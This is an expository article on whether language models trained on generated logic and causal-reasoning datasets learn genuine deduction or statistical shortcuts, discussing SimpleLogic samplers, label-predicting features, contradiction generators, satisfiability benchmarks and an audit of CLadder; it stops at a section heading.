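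Its first layer turns each rule into a row of numbers with slots for three conditions and a conclusion, and fills any unused condition slot with a dummy that is always true. In each later layer, every condition looks through the other rows for a matching conclusion and copies its truth value. The copying is slightly imprecise, so "true" arrives as a number between 0.8 and 1, and "false" as a number between 0 and 0.2. The layer adds up the three values to get *s*, then sets the rule's conclusion to

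10 × [max(0, *s* − 2.3) − max(0, *s* − 2.4)]

If all three conditions are true, *s* is at least 2.4 and the result is 1. If any is false, *s* is at most 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2 and the result is 0. Each layer therefore carries out one round of forward chaining.

So if a trained BERT fails, the cause isn't a lack of capacity. But the proof doesn't show that training would find these weights.

### Two ways to draw the same puzzles

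If the items in a training set were picked uniformly from all possible ones, over 99.99% of them would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, because there are far more ways to fill in a large item than a small one. Zhang and colleagues wrote two other samplers to get a better spread of sizes.

The rules-first sampler, called Rule-Priority, draws the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules uniformly from their ranges, then fills in the facts and rules at random. It picks a random query and computes the label by forward chaining.

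The labels-first sampler (Label-Priority) starts by arranging the adjectives in layers and labelling each one True or False at random. The True adjectives in the first layer become the facts. Each adjective in a later layer gets a rule whose conditions come from the previous layer and have the same label as the adjective. The sampler then adds random rules, but leaves out any whose conditions are all True and whose conclusion is False. Every True adjective therefore has a proof and no False one does, so the labels are correct here too.

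According to Zhang and colleagues, either sampler could produce any SimpleLogic item. As printed, the labels-first procedure seems to miss some, such as items where the only rule for a provable adjective combines a fact with something derived from that fact. But an item's correct label doesn't depend on which sampler produced it, so a model that had learned forward chaining would do well on items from both.

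### Near-perfect scores that don't transfer

Zhang and colleagues trained one BERT model on each sampler's output, with equal numbers of items at each depth, and tested both models on items from both samplers. The table shows the percentage correct at each depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
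| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

Both models seem to have mastered the puzzles when they are tested on examples from the sampler they were trained on. When the sampler changes, the rules-first model's accuracy drops from 95.5% to 57.3% at depth 6, and the labels-first model gets only 53.0% at depth 2. This is an unusually clean test of transfer because the sentence patterns, vocabulary and label meanings all stay the same.

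The labels-first model might have struggled partly because its training data never required certain kinds of proof. That can't explain the rules-first model's failure, since the rules-first sampler has no such gap.

The labels-first model may have done better at depth 6 than at depth 2 because the labels were less evenly split at depth 6. *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) used the same dataset, and about 65% of its rules-first test items were True at depth 2, but only about 24% at depth 6. If the original test set had a similar mix, always answering True would score about 65% at depth 2, and always answering False would score about 76% at depth 6. The model scored lower than this at both depths.

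Training on both samplers didn't solve the problem. A BERT model trained on a mixture of the two scored 95.6% on new depth-6 items from the same mixture. Zhang and colleagues then altered the labels-first sampler slightly, so that its items tended to offer more alternative proofs. The model scored 80.3% at depth 3 and 55.2% at depth 6 on these items.

Individual figures in these experiments can change a lot from run to run, so any one of them is weak evidence. When Enström and colleagues repeated the BERT training, the labels-first model got 92.5% of rules-first items right at depth 1, compared with 66.9% originally. But the overall pattern was the same, and the rules-first model got 50.0% of labels-first items right at depth 6. Zhang and colleagues also saw the pattern in T5, another language model of BERT's generation.

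### Why the number of rules predicts the label

Adding a rule to an item can make an unprovable query provable, but never the reverse. Items with more rules therefore tend to be labelled True more often.

Suppose an item has 20 adjectives and 5 facts, and the query isn't one of the facts. Suppose also that each rule has a single condition, and that the sampler picks conditions and conclusions at random. The chance that a given rule proves the query directly from a fact is 5/20 × 1/19, or about 0.013. With *m* rules, the chance that at least one of them does so is

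1 − (1 − 0.013)^*m*

This is about 12% for 10 rules and 65% for 80. Proofs with several steps would raise both figures.

The real data show the same trend. Of the rules-first items with 38 rules, 49.9% are True, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model that answered True whenever an item had more than 40 rules would beat random guessing without reading any of them.

The number of rules is therefore a statistical feature, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it is inherent to logical reasoning problems. They found that it correlates with the label under both samplers and under uniform sampling. Logic doesn't require this correlation, since a programmer could deliberately give the longest lists of rules to False queries, but a sampler that isn't designed to prevent it will nearly always produce it. Its exact shape differs between samplers, so a model that relies on it can do well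 on one sampler's items and badly on another's.

The number of facts predicts the label in much the same way. A less obvious feature is what Zhang and colleagues call the branching factor, the average number of adjectives per rule, with each fact treated as a rule of length one:

branching factor = (number of facts + total length of all rules) / (number of facts + number of rules)

A rule's length includes its conclusion. The 36 rules in the item about frail Alice contain 100 adjectives in total, so the item's branching factor is (1 + 100)/(1 + 36) = 2.73. A higher branching factor usually makes True less likely, because a rule with more conditions is harder to satisfy. In the example with 20 adjectives and 5 facts, a rule with three conditions is about 25 times less likely to prove the query directly than a rule with one.

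### Removing one feature

To check whether BERT was using the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the rules-first set in which that number says nothing about the label. They wanted it to meet three conditions:

1. For any given number of rules, half the items are True and half are False.
2. Each number of rules is as common as it was before.
3. The set is as large as before.

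Deleting surplus items balances the labels but changes the proportions of item sizes. In the original set, deletion would leave only 339 of the 2,322 items with 80 rules but 6,822 of the 6,860 items with 38 rules, making large items much rarer. To keep the original proportions, the programmer has to generate far more items than the final set needs.

The amount of extra work depends on how lopsided the labels are. If a share *p* of the items with some feature value are True, the largest balanced subset keeps 2 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) of them. The generator must therefore produce at least

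*k* = 1 / [2 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*)]

times as many items as the final set will contain. For 80 rules, with *p* = 0.927, *k* is about 6.8. The most lopsided value determines *k* for the whole set, because every value has to keep its original share.

Zhang and colleagues balanced only the items with up to 80 rules, which make up 90% of the set. Even so, they had to generate 5.6 million items, ten times as many as usual, which took 20 hours on a 40-core computer. They estimated that balancing items with up to 110 rules would take more than 100 times the usual work.

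BERT did transfer better to labels-first items after training on the balanced set. Its accuracy on them rose from 75.0% to 81.3% at depth 5 and from 57.3% to 68.1% at depth 6. In Enström and colleagues' replication, the gain at depth 6 was smaller, from 50.0% to 57.2%.

The original rules-first model's accuracy at depth 6 also fell, from 95.5% on the ordinary test set to 88.3% on the balanced one. Zhang and colleagues write that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. That is a bit too strong, because the balanced items also seem to be harder. Even the model trained on balanced data got 94.4% of them right, compared with 97.0% of the ordinary ones. If difficulty accounts for 2.6 points of the drop, that leaves about 4.6 of the 7.2 points attributable to reliance on the number of rules.

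### Removing several features at once

A score of 68.1% is still poor, so BERT was probably using other features as well. Removing them together is much more expensive, because a combination of features can predict the label better than any one of them. Zhang and colleagues worked out the minimum oversampling for one example:

| Items with… | Share that are True | Minimum oversampling |
|---|---|---|
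| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 times |
| 15 facts, that branching factor and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

The last figure follows from the formula for *k*, since 1/(2 × 0.009) = 55.6. All three figures are lower bounds, because other combinations of values may be more lopsided. The figure grows roughly exponentially with the number of features, and nobody can list every feature that a neural network might find.

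The second row also shows how features can interact. A high branching factor on its own makes True less likely, but here it goes with more True labels, probably because facts lower the average, so an item with 15 facts usually needs many rules to reach 2.7. A network can learn to use such a combination even if no person has thought of it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing many features jointly is computationally infeasible. This is true of their method, which generates items at random and deletes the surplus, but other methods can require much less computation. For example, a generator could write two questions for every set of facts and rules, one whose answer is True and one whose answer is False. For the item about Alice, these could be "long" and "disgusted". Both questions would have the same number of facts, number of rules and branching factor, so no combination of the three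 could predict the label. The generator would have to discard only the sets for which it can't find a question of each kind.

With pairing, the labels would still be partly predictable from features that involve the query, such as how many rules have it as their conclusion. But pairing shows that the 55.6-fold overhead comes from the method, not from a general limit.

### Training on proofs instead of answers

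The BERT experiments trained a small model on hundreds of thousands of puzzles using only their True or False labels. They don't rule out that other training could teach deduction, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that learning to reason from data is difficult in general. Later studies changed what the model had to produce, how the sampler worked or which models were tested.

Enström and colleagues kept the SimpleLogic items but added the proofs. They used BART, a model about the size of BERT that can also write text. One version learned to write a whole proof followed by True or False. The other learned to name only the next rule to apply. An ordinary program applied that rule, added its conclusion to the facts and gave the updated item back to BART. This repeated until BART answered True or False. The table compares both versions with the researchers' BERT replication, averaged over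 all depths.

| What the model learned to produce | Rules-first, same sampler | Rules-first, other sampler | Labels-first, same sampler | Labels-first, other sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only (BERT) | 98.5 | 84.7 | 98.6 | 75.0 |
| Whole proof, then label | 84.5 | 75.2 | 93.9 | 80.6 |
| One step at a time | 99.99 | 99.99 | 99.98 | 99.87 |

Writing out whole proofs didn't stop the model from using shortcuts. The share of False items rises with depth, and the labels-first version of the model seems to have learned this pattern, since at depth 6 it recognised only 3% of the True queries among rules-first items.

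The one-step version performed almost the same regardless of which sampler the items came from. This is probably because the number of rules in an item doesn't help predict which rule to apply next, so the shortcut doesn't help with most of what the model has to learn. At least 99.1% of its proofs also had no faulty or missing steps. A few of the remaining errors came from BART's earlier training on ordinary English. For example, it proved that Alice was adorable when the query was whether she was cute.

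However, BART had a lot of help from the program, which kept track of what was already proved and prompted it again whenever it suggested a rule that didn't apply. Splitting the proofs into steps also produced almost four million training examples. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether BART could carry out a long deduction alone. But the items had the same lopsided labels as before, so a model can train on lopsided labels without learning a shortcut.

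### Learning to search from answers alone

A model can also learn a real algorithm from answers alone if the sampler is good enough. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of neural network that BERT and nearly all large language models use. Each item was a set of points connected by one-way arrows, and the model had to name the next point on a path from a start to a goal. The task is equivalent to finding a proof when every rule has a single condition.

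Saparov and colleagues designed one of their samplers so that simple heuristics wouldn't work and short and long searches were equally common. A six-layer model trained on 883 million items from this sampler was almost perfect on new ones and on items from two simpler samplers. A model trained on the simplest sampler did badly on longer searches, which that sampler rarely produced.

They also found that the model stored, for each point, a record of the points reachable from it, and that each layer combined these records to include more distant points. The distance the model could search therefore grew exponentially with the number of layers, whereas the hand-built BERT advances only one step per layer.

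This is a clear counterexample to the idea that training on answers can teach only shortcuts, but it also shows how demanding such training can be. The items had no more than 41 points, and larger networks were harder to learn even for models with more parameters. Letting the model write out its search made the task easier, but it still struggled with larger networks. A model trained on items that needed searches of at most 12 steps could manage searches of 13 and 14 steps, but nothing longer.

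### Larger models

Fine-tuning larger models on written-out reasoning has given encouraging but mixed results. *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on problems that needed 16 to 19 steps, more than any in their training data. Accuracy was only about 10% lower than on problems with 12 to 15 steps, and the models also did well on datasets they hadn't trained on. The study interprets this as a sign of genuine logical reasoning. Yet only 40.9% of one fine-tuned Llama model's solutions consisted entirely of valid steps, though GPT-4o's share was lower.

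The broadest recent evidence comes from ProofGrid, a 2026 benchmark by Arkoudas and Batzoglou. One of its tasks gives models 300 short proofs, half of them correct, and asks whether each is valid. A model that rejects a proof must also identify the first error and its type. Arkoudas and Batzoglou scored the verdicts both alone and together with these explanations, which shows how often a model correctly rejected a proof without correctly explaining the error.

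| Model | Correct verdict | Correct full answer | Share of correct verdicts it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% | 45% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% | 97% |

GPT-4o's verdicts were no better than chance. DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, which is enough to get nearly half the verdicts right without checking any proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that the gap between verdicts and full answers shrinks for the best models because, they say, these models "rely less on superficial patterns". In earlier work, Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models more often giving correct answers that their reasoning didn't support.

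Some of the narrowing is inevitable, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou acknowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 94% of the full answers right, so its verdicts couldn't have scored more than 6 points higher. The last column of the table is less sensitive to this ceiling and shows the same trend. But the trend doesn't prove their explanation, because a weaker model might notice that a proof is wrong but fail to find the exact line.

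ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks are more convincing because they have no label to guess. The model is given premises and a conclusion that follows from them, and a program checks the proof it writes. On the 400 generated problems in the easiest of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote valid proofs for 99%, and GPT-4o for 15%. These scores allow for minor slips in notation, and under strict checking they fall to 93%, 92% and 10%. The problems are small, with three-quarters involving at most three basic statements that can be true or false, but counting the premises still wouldn't help a model write a valid proof.

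## How random sampling sets the difficulty a model learns

The two SimpleLogic samplers produced items with different statistical features, and BERT relied on those features. A sampler also determines which kinds of proof appear in training, and a model trained mostly on short proofs may not learn to find long ones. Schlegel and colleagues provide the most useful evidence here, because they recorded a proof for each contradictory item and could sort the items by proof length.

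### Five fragments of English

Schlegel and colleagues call a consistent set of sentences satisfiable and an inconsistent one contradictory. Their own example has one more step than the earlier one about artists and beekeepers:

- Every artist is a beekeeper.
- Every beekeeper is a carpenter.
- No carpenter is a dentist.
- Some artist is a dentist.

The set is contradictory, because the artist who is a dentist would also have to be a carpenter.

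The researchers wrote generators for five fragments of English, each a small group of sentence forms with exact logical meanings. The theorem prover that labelled the items also gave a proof of each contradiction, and the researchers recorded the number of lines in the proof and how many of the item's sentences it used.

For each fragment, they trained RoBERTa, Electra and XLNet, three models similar to BERT, on 60,000 random items of 15 to 30 sentences, and tested them on items with different nouns and verbs. The table shows the three models' average accuracy in percent.

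| Fragment | Example | 15–30 sentences | 30–40 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | Every non-artist is a beekeeper | 76 | 64 |
| Verbs | Every artist chases some beekeeper | 93 | 89 |
| Relative clauses | Every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter | 94 | 94 |
| Negated relative clauses | Every artist who is not a dentist is a carpenter | 80 | 82 |
| Verbs and negated nouns | No non-beekeeper bewitches any non-artist | 74 | 72 |

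These results are encouraging. The lower averages come largely from XLNet, which scored about 61% on three of the fragments, while the other two models scored at least 79% on all five. Accuracy hardly fell on longer problems, except in the noun fragment.

But the scores don't follow the theoretical difficulty of the fragments. In the worst case, deciding satisfiability takes exponential time in the fragment with verbs and negated nouns, while the noun fragment is among the easiest. Yet the models scored 74% on one and 76% on the other. The random items probably contain little of what makes the harder fragment hard.

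### Longer problems, equally short proofs

The prover needed an average of 3.50 sentences to show a contradiction in items with 15 to 30 sentences, and 3.58 in items with 30 to 45. The longer items mostly had more filler, so good scores on them don't show that the models could follow longer chains of reasoning.

A rough calculation for the noun fragment shows why the contradictions don't grow. An item with *s* sentences has about 0.8*s* nouns, 0.8*s* sentences with "every" or "no", and 0.2*s* with "some". A graph with one point for each noun and one for its negation has 1.6*s* points. Each sentence with "every" or "no" adds two arrows. For example, "Every artist is a beekeeper" adds one from "artist" to "beekeeper" and another from "not a beekeeper" to "not an artist". The graph therefore has 1.6*s* arrows, or one per point on average.

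A chain from "artist" to "not a dentist" contradicts "Some artist is a dentist". With one arrow per point, about one chain of *k* arrows starts at an average point, and it ends at any particular point with probability 1/(1.6*s*). The expected number of contradictions with *k* arrows is therefore about

0.2*s* × 1/(1.6*s*) = 1/8

The number of sentences cancels out, as it does for the other main routes to a contradiction, such as a chain from "artist" to "not an artist". Adding sentences and nouns in the same proportions therefore doesn't make short contradictions rarer.

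### Training on easy and hard contradictions

To test whether the models had learned only the common kinds of proof, Schlegel and colleagues trained them on two new sets. The contradictory items had proofs of at least 6 lines in one set, which is close to the ordinary random mix, and at least 22 lines in the other. Both sets also contained random satisfiable items.

They then tested the models on easy contradictions, with proofs of 12 lines or fewer, and hard ones, with proofs of 42 lines or more. The table again shows the three models' average accuracy, in percent.

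| Fragment | Ordinary mix: satisfiable | Ordinary mix: easy | Ordinary mix: hard | Long proofs: satisfiable | Long proofs: easy | Long proofs: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 61 | 98 | 84 | 57 | 68 | 100 |
| Verbs | 87 | 99 | 74 | 89 | 61 | 94 |
| Relative clauses | 90 | 99 | 70 | 86 | 33 | 99 |
| Negated relative clauses | 53 | 70 | 42 | 50 | 61 | 96 |
| Verbs and negated nouns | 58 | 98 | 70 | 52 | 72 | 73 |

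The relative-clause results are the clearest, because the models also did well on satisfiable items. After training on the ordinary mix, they correctly classified 99% of easy contradictions and 70% of hard ones. After training on long proofs, they correctly classified 99% of hard contradictions but only 33% of easy ones.

In the noun fragment, XLNet recognised 91% of hard contradictions after training on the ordinary mix, but much of this apparent success came from favouring the answer "contradictory", which it also gave for 67% of satisfiable items.

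The models may have done worse on the hard items than the easy ones simply because unfamiliar problems are difficult. A model might know how to combine sentences but be unable to do it enough times. The share of proofs with 12 lines or fewer ranges from 29% to 86% across fragments, although Schlegel and colleagues, who report these figures, say short proofs are the overwhelming majority in every fragment. The ordinary mix therefore contained many longer proofs in some fragments, and the models still did worse on the hard items.

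The drop in accuracy from hard to easy items is better evidence of a learned labelling rule. A general method that can find a long chain should also find a short one, and the easy items used the same sentence forms as the hard ones. Yet the relative-clause models labelled two-thirds of the easy contradictions satisfiable, which is worse than guessing.

The filter that removed short proofs may have created the rule. It applied only to contradictory items, so any feature associated with long proofs would also have helped to predict the label. Easy contradictions lack such features, so the model would label them satisfiable. Nobody has identified the features, so this explanation is still a guess.

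### Building a contradiction and its satisfiable twin

Schlegel and colleagues also built items around contradictions of a chosen size instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. For the noun fragment, the method has three steps:

1. Write a chain of sentences that produces a contradiction of the chosen size.
2. Add random sentences, checking that they don't create a smaller contradiction.
3. To make a satisfiable item, reverse one implication in the chain and check that the whole set is now satisfiable.

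For example, in the set about the artist, "Every beekeeper is a carpenter" becomes "Every carpenter is a beekeeper". The artist can now be a beekeeper and a dentist without being a carpenter, so the contradiction disappears. The two versions have the same words and the same number of sentences of each form, so counting words or sentence forms can't distinguish them.

Models trained on random items scored only 65% on the constructed items in the noun fragment and 53% in the verb fragment. In the noun fragment, RoBERTa did best on chains of length two after training on ordinary random items. After training on long proofs, it did best on chains of length five and worse on both shorter and longer ones. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, since longer chains should be steadily harder.

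Models could learn the constructed items by training on them. RoBERTa trained on noun chains of length two to six and scored 96% on a test with chains of up to ten, but the other two models failed to learn this set. In the verb fragment, all three models scored 100%, even though the test included larger contradictions than the training set.

The same models scored 54% on random noun items and 48% on random verb items. Schlegel and colleagues expected the failure in the verb fragment, because the constructed set had only one of the fragment's roughly half-dozen kinds of contradiction. In the smallest version of that kind, every artist is both a beekeeper and a carpenter, and every dentist admires every beekeeper but no carpenter. If there is at least one artist and one dentist, the dentist must both admire and not admire the artist. About 90% of contradictory random items in this fragment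 have a contradiction that doesn't involve verbs, and the models had learned nothing about those from the constructed set.

The researchers did not expect the failure in the noun fragment, where the constructed set covered every possible kind of contradiction. This failure is therefore better evidence that the model had learned something specific to the constructed items. But the result comes from one model on one fragment, and random items can differ from constructed ones in other ways, such as by containing several contradictions at once.

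The two low scores may also have come from models giving the same answer to every item. The more common label makes up 54% of random noun items and 52% of random verb items, so a model that did this could score exactly 54% on the noun items and 48% on the verb items. All three models scored 48% on the verb items, which makes this explanation more likely. They may have learned to detect only one kind of contradiction and answered "satisfiable" every time because they didn't detect it.

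When RoBERTa trained on both constructed sets together, its accuracy on random verb items rose to 88%, so the missing kinds of contradiction explain most of its failure on the verb fragment. This makes the noun failure more puzzling, because RoBERTa could apparently use what it had learned from noun chains on random verb items.

### Scoring twins as pairs

Twins can also show that a model favours one answer. Zhang, Chen and Chen (*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, 2026) made small edits to contradictory logical formulas until they became satisfiable, and gave credit only when a model classified both versions correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets 50% of the individual formulas right but none of the pairs, while random guessing gets 25% of the pairs.

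On formulas with 25 variables (basic statements that can be true or false), GPT-5 got 79% of the pairs right. The other models classified around 50% of individual formulas correctly but often got fewer than 20% of the pairs, fewer than random guessing would, because most of them favoured "satisfiable". These models had not trained on the generator's output, so their failures aren't evidence that they learned its labelling rule. GPT-5's score fell to 35% with 50 variables, but only about a fifth of its runs finished in time, so the drop is weak evidence about its reasoning.

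Asking for a solution is another way to detect guessing. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) asked models to give values for the variables whenever they called a formula satisfiable. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly labelled every item in one satisfiable set, but gave working values for only 1.7% of them. In a set of unsatisfiable formulas with five clauses each, it labelled none correctly. Qwen3-Next labelled every item in both sets correctly and found working values for 91.7% of the satisfiable ones. Each figure comes from ten formulas in six wordings, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

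### Sampling where the answer is uncertain

Computer scientists have long known that randomly generated logic problems are often easy. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (Richardson and Sabharwal, 2021) applied this finding to language models, using rules such as "If carrot and not steak then apples". A set of rules is satisfiable if some choice of foods obeys all of them.

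With ten foods there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible choices. Each rule mentions three foods and forbids one of their eight combinations, so *m* random rules leave an average of

1,024 × (7/8)^*m*

choices. That is about 71 for 20 rules, 3.3 for 43 rules and 0.02 for 80 rules. Nearly every set with 20 rules is therefore satisfiable and nearly every set with 80 is contradictory, so a model can guess the label by counting. In large problems, the change happens at about 4.3 rules per food. Around that ratio, about half the sets are satisfiable, and standard solvers also tend to need the most work.

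Richardson and Sabharwal trained three T5 models on ten-food problems, each with a different sampler. The first sampler drew mostly from this critical region, the second from a wide range of ratios, and the third from the two easy extremes. They tested all three models on problems with five to ten foods.

| Training problems | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Easy extremes | 88.4% | 77.1% |
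| Wide range | 89.7% | 78.7% |
| Critical region | 92.4% | 86.4% |

Training on the critical region helped Richardson and Sabharwal's models on both tests, whereas Schlegel and colleagues' models did much worse on easy contradictions after training on hard ones. The results are compatible because the studies define "hard" differently. Richardson and Sabharwal chose a region where the number of rules doesn't reveal the answer, which can still contain simple contradictions, while Schlegel and colleagues removed all the simple contradictions. This is a reason to add hard items to a training set without filtering out all the easy ones.

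Richardson and Sabharwal also examined RuleTaker, an established set of generated problems about facts and rules. A solver working on these problems hardly ever had to backtrack, which means abandoning an assumption that had led to a contradiction. T5 and RoBERTa models trained on RuleTaker scored 97.5% and 98.7% on RuleTaker's own test, but 57.7% and 59.6% on harder problems in the same language, where guessing would score 50%.

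This shows that the RuleTaker scores don't measure reasoning in the whole language, but it isn't good evidence that models learned a labelling rule. The harder problems can require a search with backtracking, which RuleTaker problems rarely did, so a model could have learned correct forward chaining from RuleTaker and still failed them.

Sampling from the critical region doesn't guarantee hard problems either. About half of Schlegel and colleagues' items were satisfiable, which places their sample roughly in that region, but they still got mostly short contradictions. In *Natural Language Satisfiability*, a later study from the same university, Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025) found that a theorem prover took much longer on items from the region than on ordinary random ones, but they acknowledged that some items were probably still trivial.

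One of their results supports this. T5 scored 70.1% on their most complex fragment after training on 120,000 items from it, and 82.2% when they added 480,000 items from four simpler fragments. Madusanka and colleagues suggest that simple sentences often decide the answer even in complex items, which made them question how difficult the data were. The extra practice may also have helped in other ways.

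### Problems with at most three steps

*There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs* (Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues, 2025) tests models on items that need at most three steps, so long proofs can't be the cause of any errors. The premises are statements such as "Alice is judgmental or Alice is timid" and "Alice is not timid", and the model must answer whether another statement follows from them.

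Ariyani and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 100,000 items each. They then tested them on new items from the same generator and on items from simplified versions of SimpleLogic's rules-first and labels-first samplers. On three-step problems, Llama 3.2 3B scored 97.2% on the same-generator test, 85.6% on the rules-first test and 68.8% on the labels-first test. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97.6%, 97.2% and 98.0% on the same tests. They write that all the fine-tuned models did considerably worse on the other samplers, but Llama 3.1 8B did not on three-step problems.

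They used Llama 3.1 8B to test changes that leave the correct answer the same. The table shows the model's accuracy over all depths, in percent.

| Change to the test items | Same generator | Rules-first | Labels-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Ten duplicated premises | 98.0 | 93.2 | 94.9 |
| Premises shuffled | 98.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Single facts moved to the start | 97.7 | 89.5 | 89.4 |

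These drops are real failures, since repeating a premise adds no information and its position should not affect the answer. But the drops are modest, and most answers remained correct. Ariyani and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shortcuts even for very simple reasoning, but sensitivity to an unfamiliar layout could also explain much of the decline.

The generator made single facts rarer towards the end of the premise list because it added premises one at a time and discarded any that contradicted the earlier ones. Suppose the earlier premises already settle 80% of the possible statements about Alice. A new single fact then contradicts them about 40% of the time, while a random "or" sentence does so only about 16% of the time, because both halves must be false for it to contradict them. As the list grows, the premises settle more statements, so the check discards single facts more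 often.

But this regularity doesn't explain the results well. Accuracy was lowest with the single facts at the start, and was 99.2% on same-generator items with them at the end. If the model had learned to rely on single facts coming early, moving them to the start should have done little harm, and moving them to the end should have done more. The order of the premises seems to matter in itself.

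Retraining helped only partly. Adding duplicates to the training items reduced the damage from duplicates, though they still hurt accuracy on labels-first items. Varying the position of single facts made results more similar across positions, but accuracy on three-step labels-first items fell.

Llama 3.1 8B did almost as well with new names and adjectives, but its accuracy on three-step problems from the same generator fell from 97.6% to 76.0% when "or" sentences were replaced with equivalent "if … then" sentences. The model seems to have learned a method tied to the sentence form it was trained on. This narrow skill isn't necessarily a labelling rule, because sentence form didn't predict the answer in training.

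OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored between 99.2% and 100% without fine-tuning when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so faulty items don't explain the fine-tuned models' failures. Its few mistakes were about word meanings, such as treating "podgy" and "overweight" as the same property. The fine-tuned models had to answer "yes" or "no" immediately, so their failures don't show what they could do if they were allowed to reason first.

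Duplicated premises could help separate the two explanations if the errors were split by label. A model that had learned to associate many premises with "yes" would make most of its new errors on statements that don't follow, whereas if the repetition itself caused the errors, they would probably occur on both labels. The published accuracies combine the labels, so they don't show which explanation is right.

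## Checking a published generator for predictable labels

The researchers who found shortcuts in SimpleLogic had trained the models themselves, so they knew what data each model was trained on. Companies rarely publish the training data of their best models. To test whether GPT-5.5 has learned a generator's labelling rule, researchers therefore have to measure how predictable the labels are, then check whether the model behaves as if it uses the features that predict them.

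The most thorough audit of this kind is the October 2026 study of CLadder by Clarke and colleagues. They conclude that the best models most likely do well on CLadder by using superficial patterns learned from its published data. The audit leaves little doubt that such patterns exist, but its evidence that the best models depend on them is much weaker, and some of its figures suggest that they don't.

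### How CLadder makes a question

Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023 to test formal reasoning about cause and effect. The generator, also described in *RE-IMAGINE* (Xu, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025), starts from a type of question and a causal graph, which is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A program computes the answer from the graph and a set of probabilities, and templates turn everything into English. The model reads some background, a description of the graph, the probabilities and a yes-or-no question.

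*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) quotes an item in which the chance that an alarm rings is 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do. The question is whether drinking coffee will increase the chance of the alarm ringing, and the correct answer is yes.

This is a treatment-effect question, one of CLadder's ten types. Many questions of this type give the chance of the outcome without the treatment first and the chance with it second, so the shortcut of comparing the first two numbers and noting "increase" or "decrease" works almost every time, even in items that list as many as seven probabilities. Questions about the effect of a treatment on the people who received it have a very similar pattern.

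### When comparing two probabilities is the right method

For the coffee question, comparing 42% with 66% is both the shortcut and the correct method. If nothing influences both coffee drinking and the alarm, the difference between the two groups is the effect of coffee. An expert would check the graph before comparing the percentages, but a model's answer doesn't show whether the model did.

The comparison can fail when there is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Suppose half the patients in a hospital have a mild illness and half have a severe one, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

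| | Share who get the drug | Recover without it | Recover with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 20% | 80% | 90% |
| Severe illness | 80% | 30% | 40% |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by 10 points for both mildly and severely ill patients. But most patients who take it are severely ill, so their overall recovery rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%. Most of those who don't take it are mildly ill, and their overall rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%. A model that compares these overall rates would conclude that the drug does harm.

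The correct calculation asks what would happen if everybody took the drug, or if nobody did. With *X* for the drug, *Y* for recovery and *Z* for severity, it is

P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *Z* = *z*) × P(*Z* = *z*)

where the sum runs over the values of *z*, and "do" means that somebody sets the treatment instead of merely observing it. This gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% with the drug and 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55% without it.

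A generator that often samples such reversals would show whether a model has learned the shortcut or the skill. If half the items were reversals, a model that compared only the overall rates would score 50%, while one that adjusted for severity would score 100%.

The order of the numbers matters too. If the item listed recovery rates by severity, the first two would be 80% and 90%, and the shortcut would give the right answer. So the generator also needs items where recovery rises in one group and falls in the other. If the drug cut recovery from 80% to 70% in mild cases but raised it from 30% to 60% in severe ones, the average would rise from 55% to 65%, even though the second number listed is lower than the first.

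CLadder contains some exceptions to the shortcut. In another item that Yu and Zhou quote, the chance of low cholesterol is 71% for patients not assigned a drug treatment and 76% for patients assigned it. The chance of having a sister is 48% for the first group and 8% for the second. The question is whether having a sister will increase the chance of low cholesterol.

The correct answer is "no", although comparing 71% with 76% suggests "yes". If the assignment affects cholesterol only through sisters, then a 40-point drop in the share of people with a sister produced a 5-point rise in the share with low cholesterol. Having a sister therefore changes the probability of low cholesterol by 5 / (−40) = −0.125, a fall of 12.5 points. Such items must be rare in the audit's data, since comparing the first two probabilities rarely gives the wrong answer there.

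### What a random forest can predict

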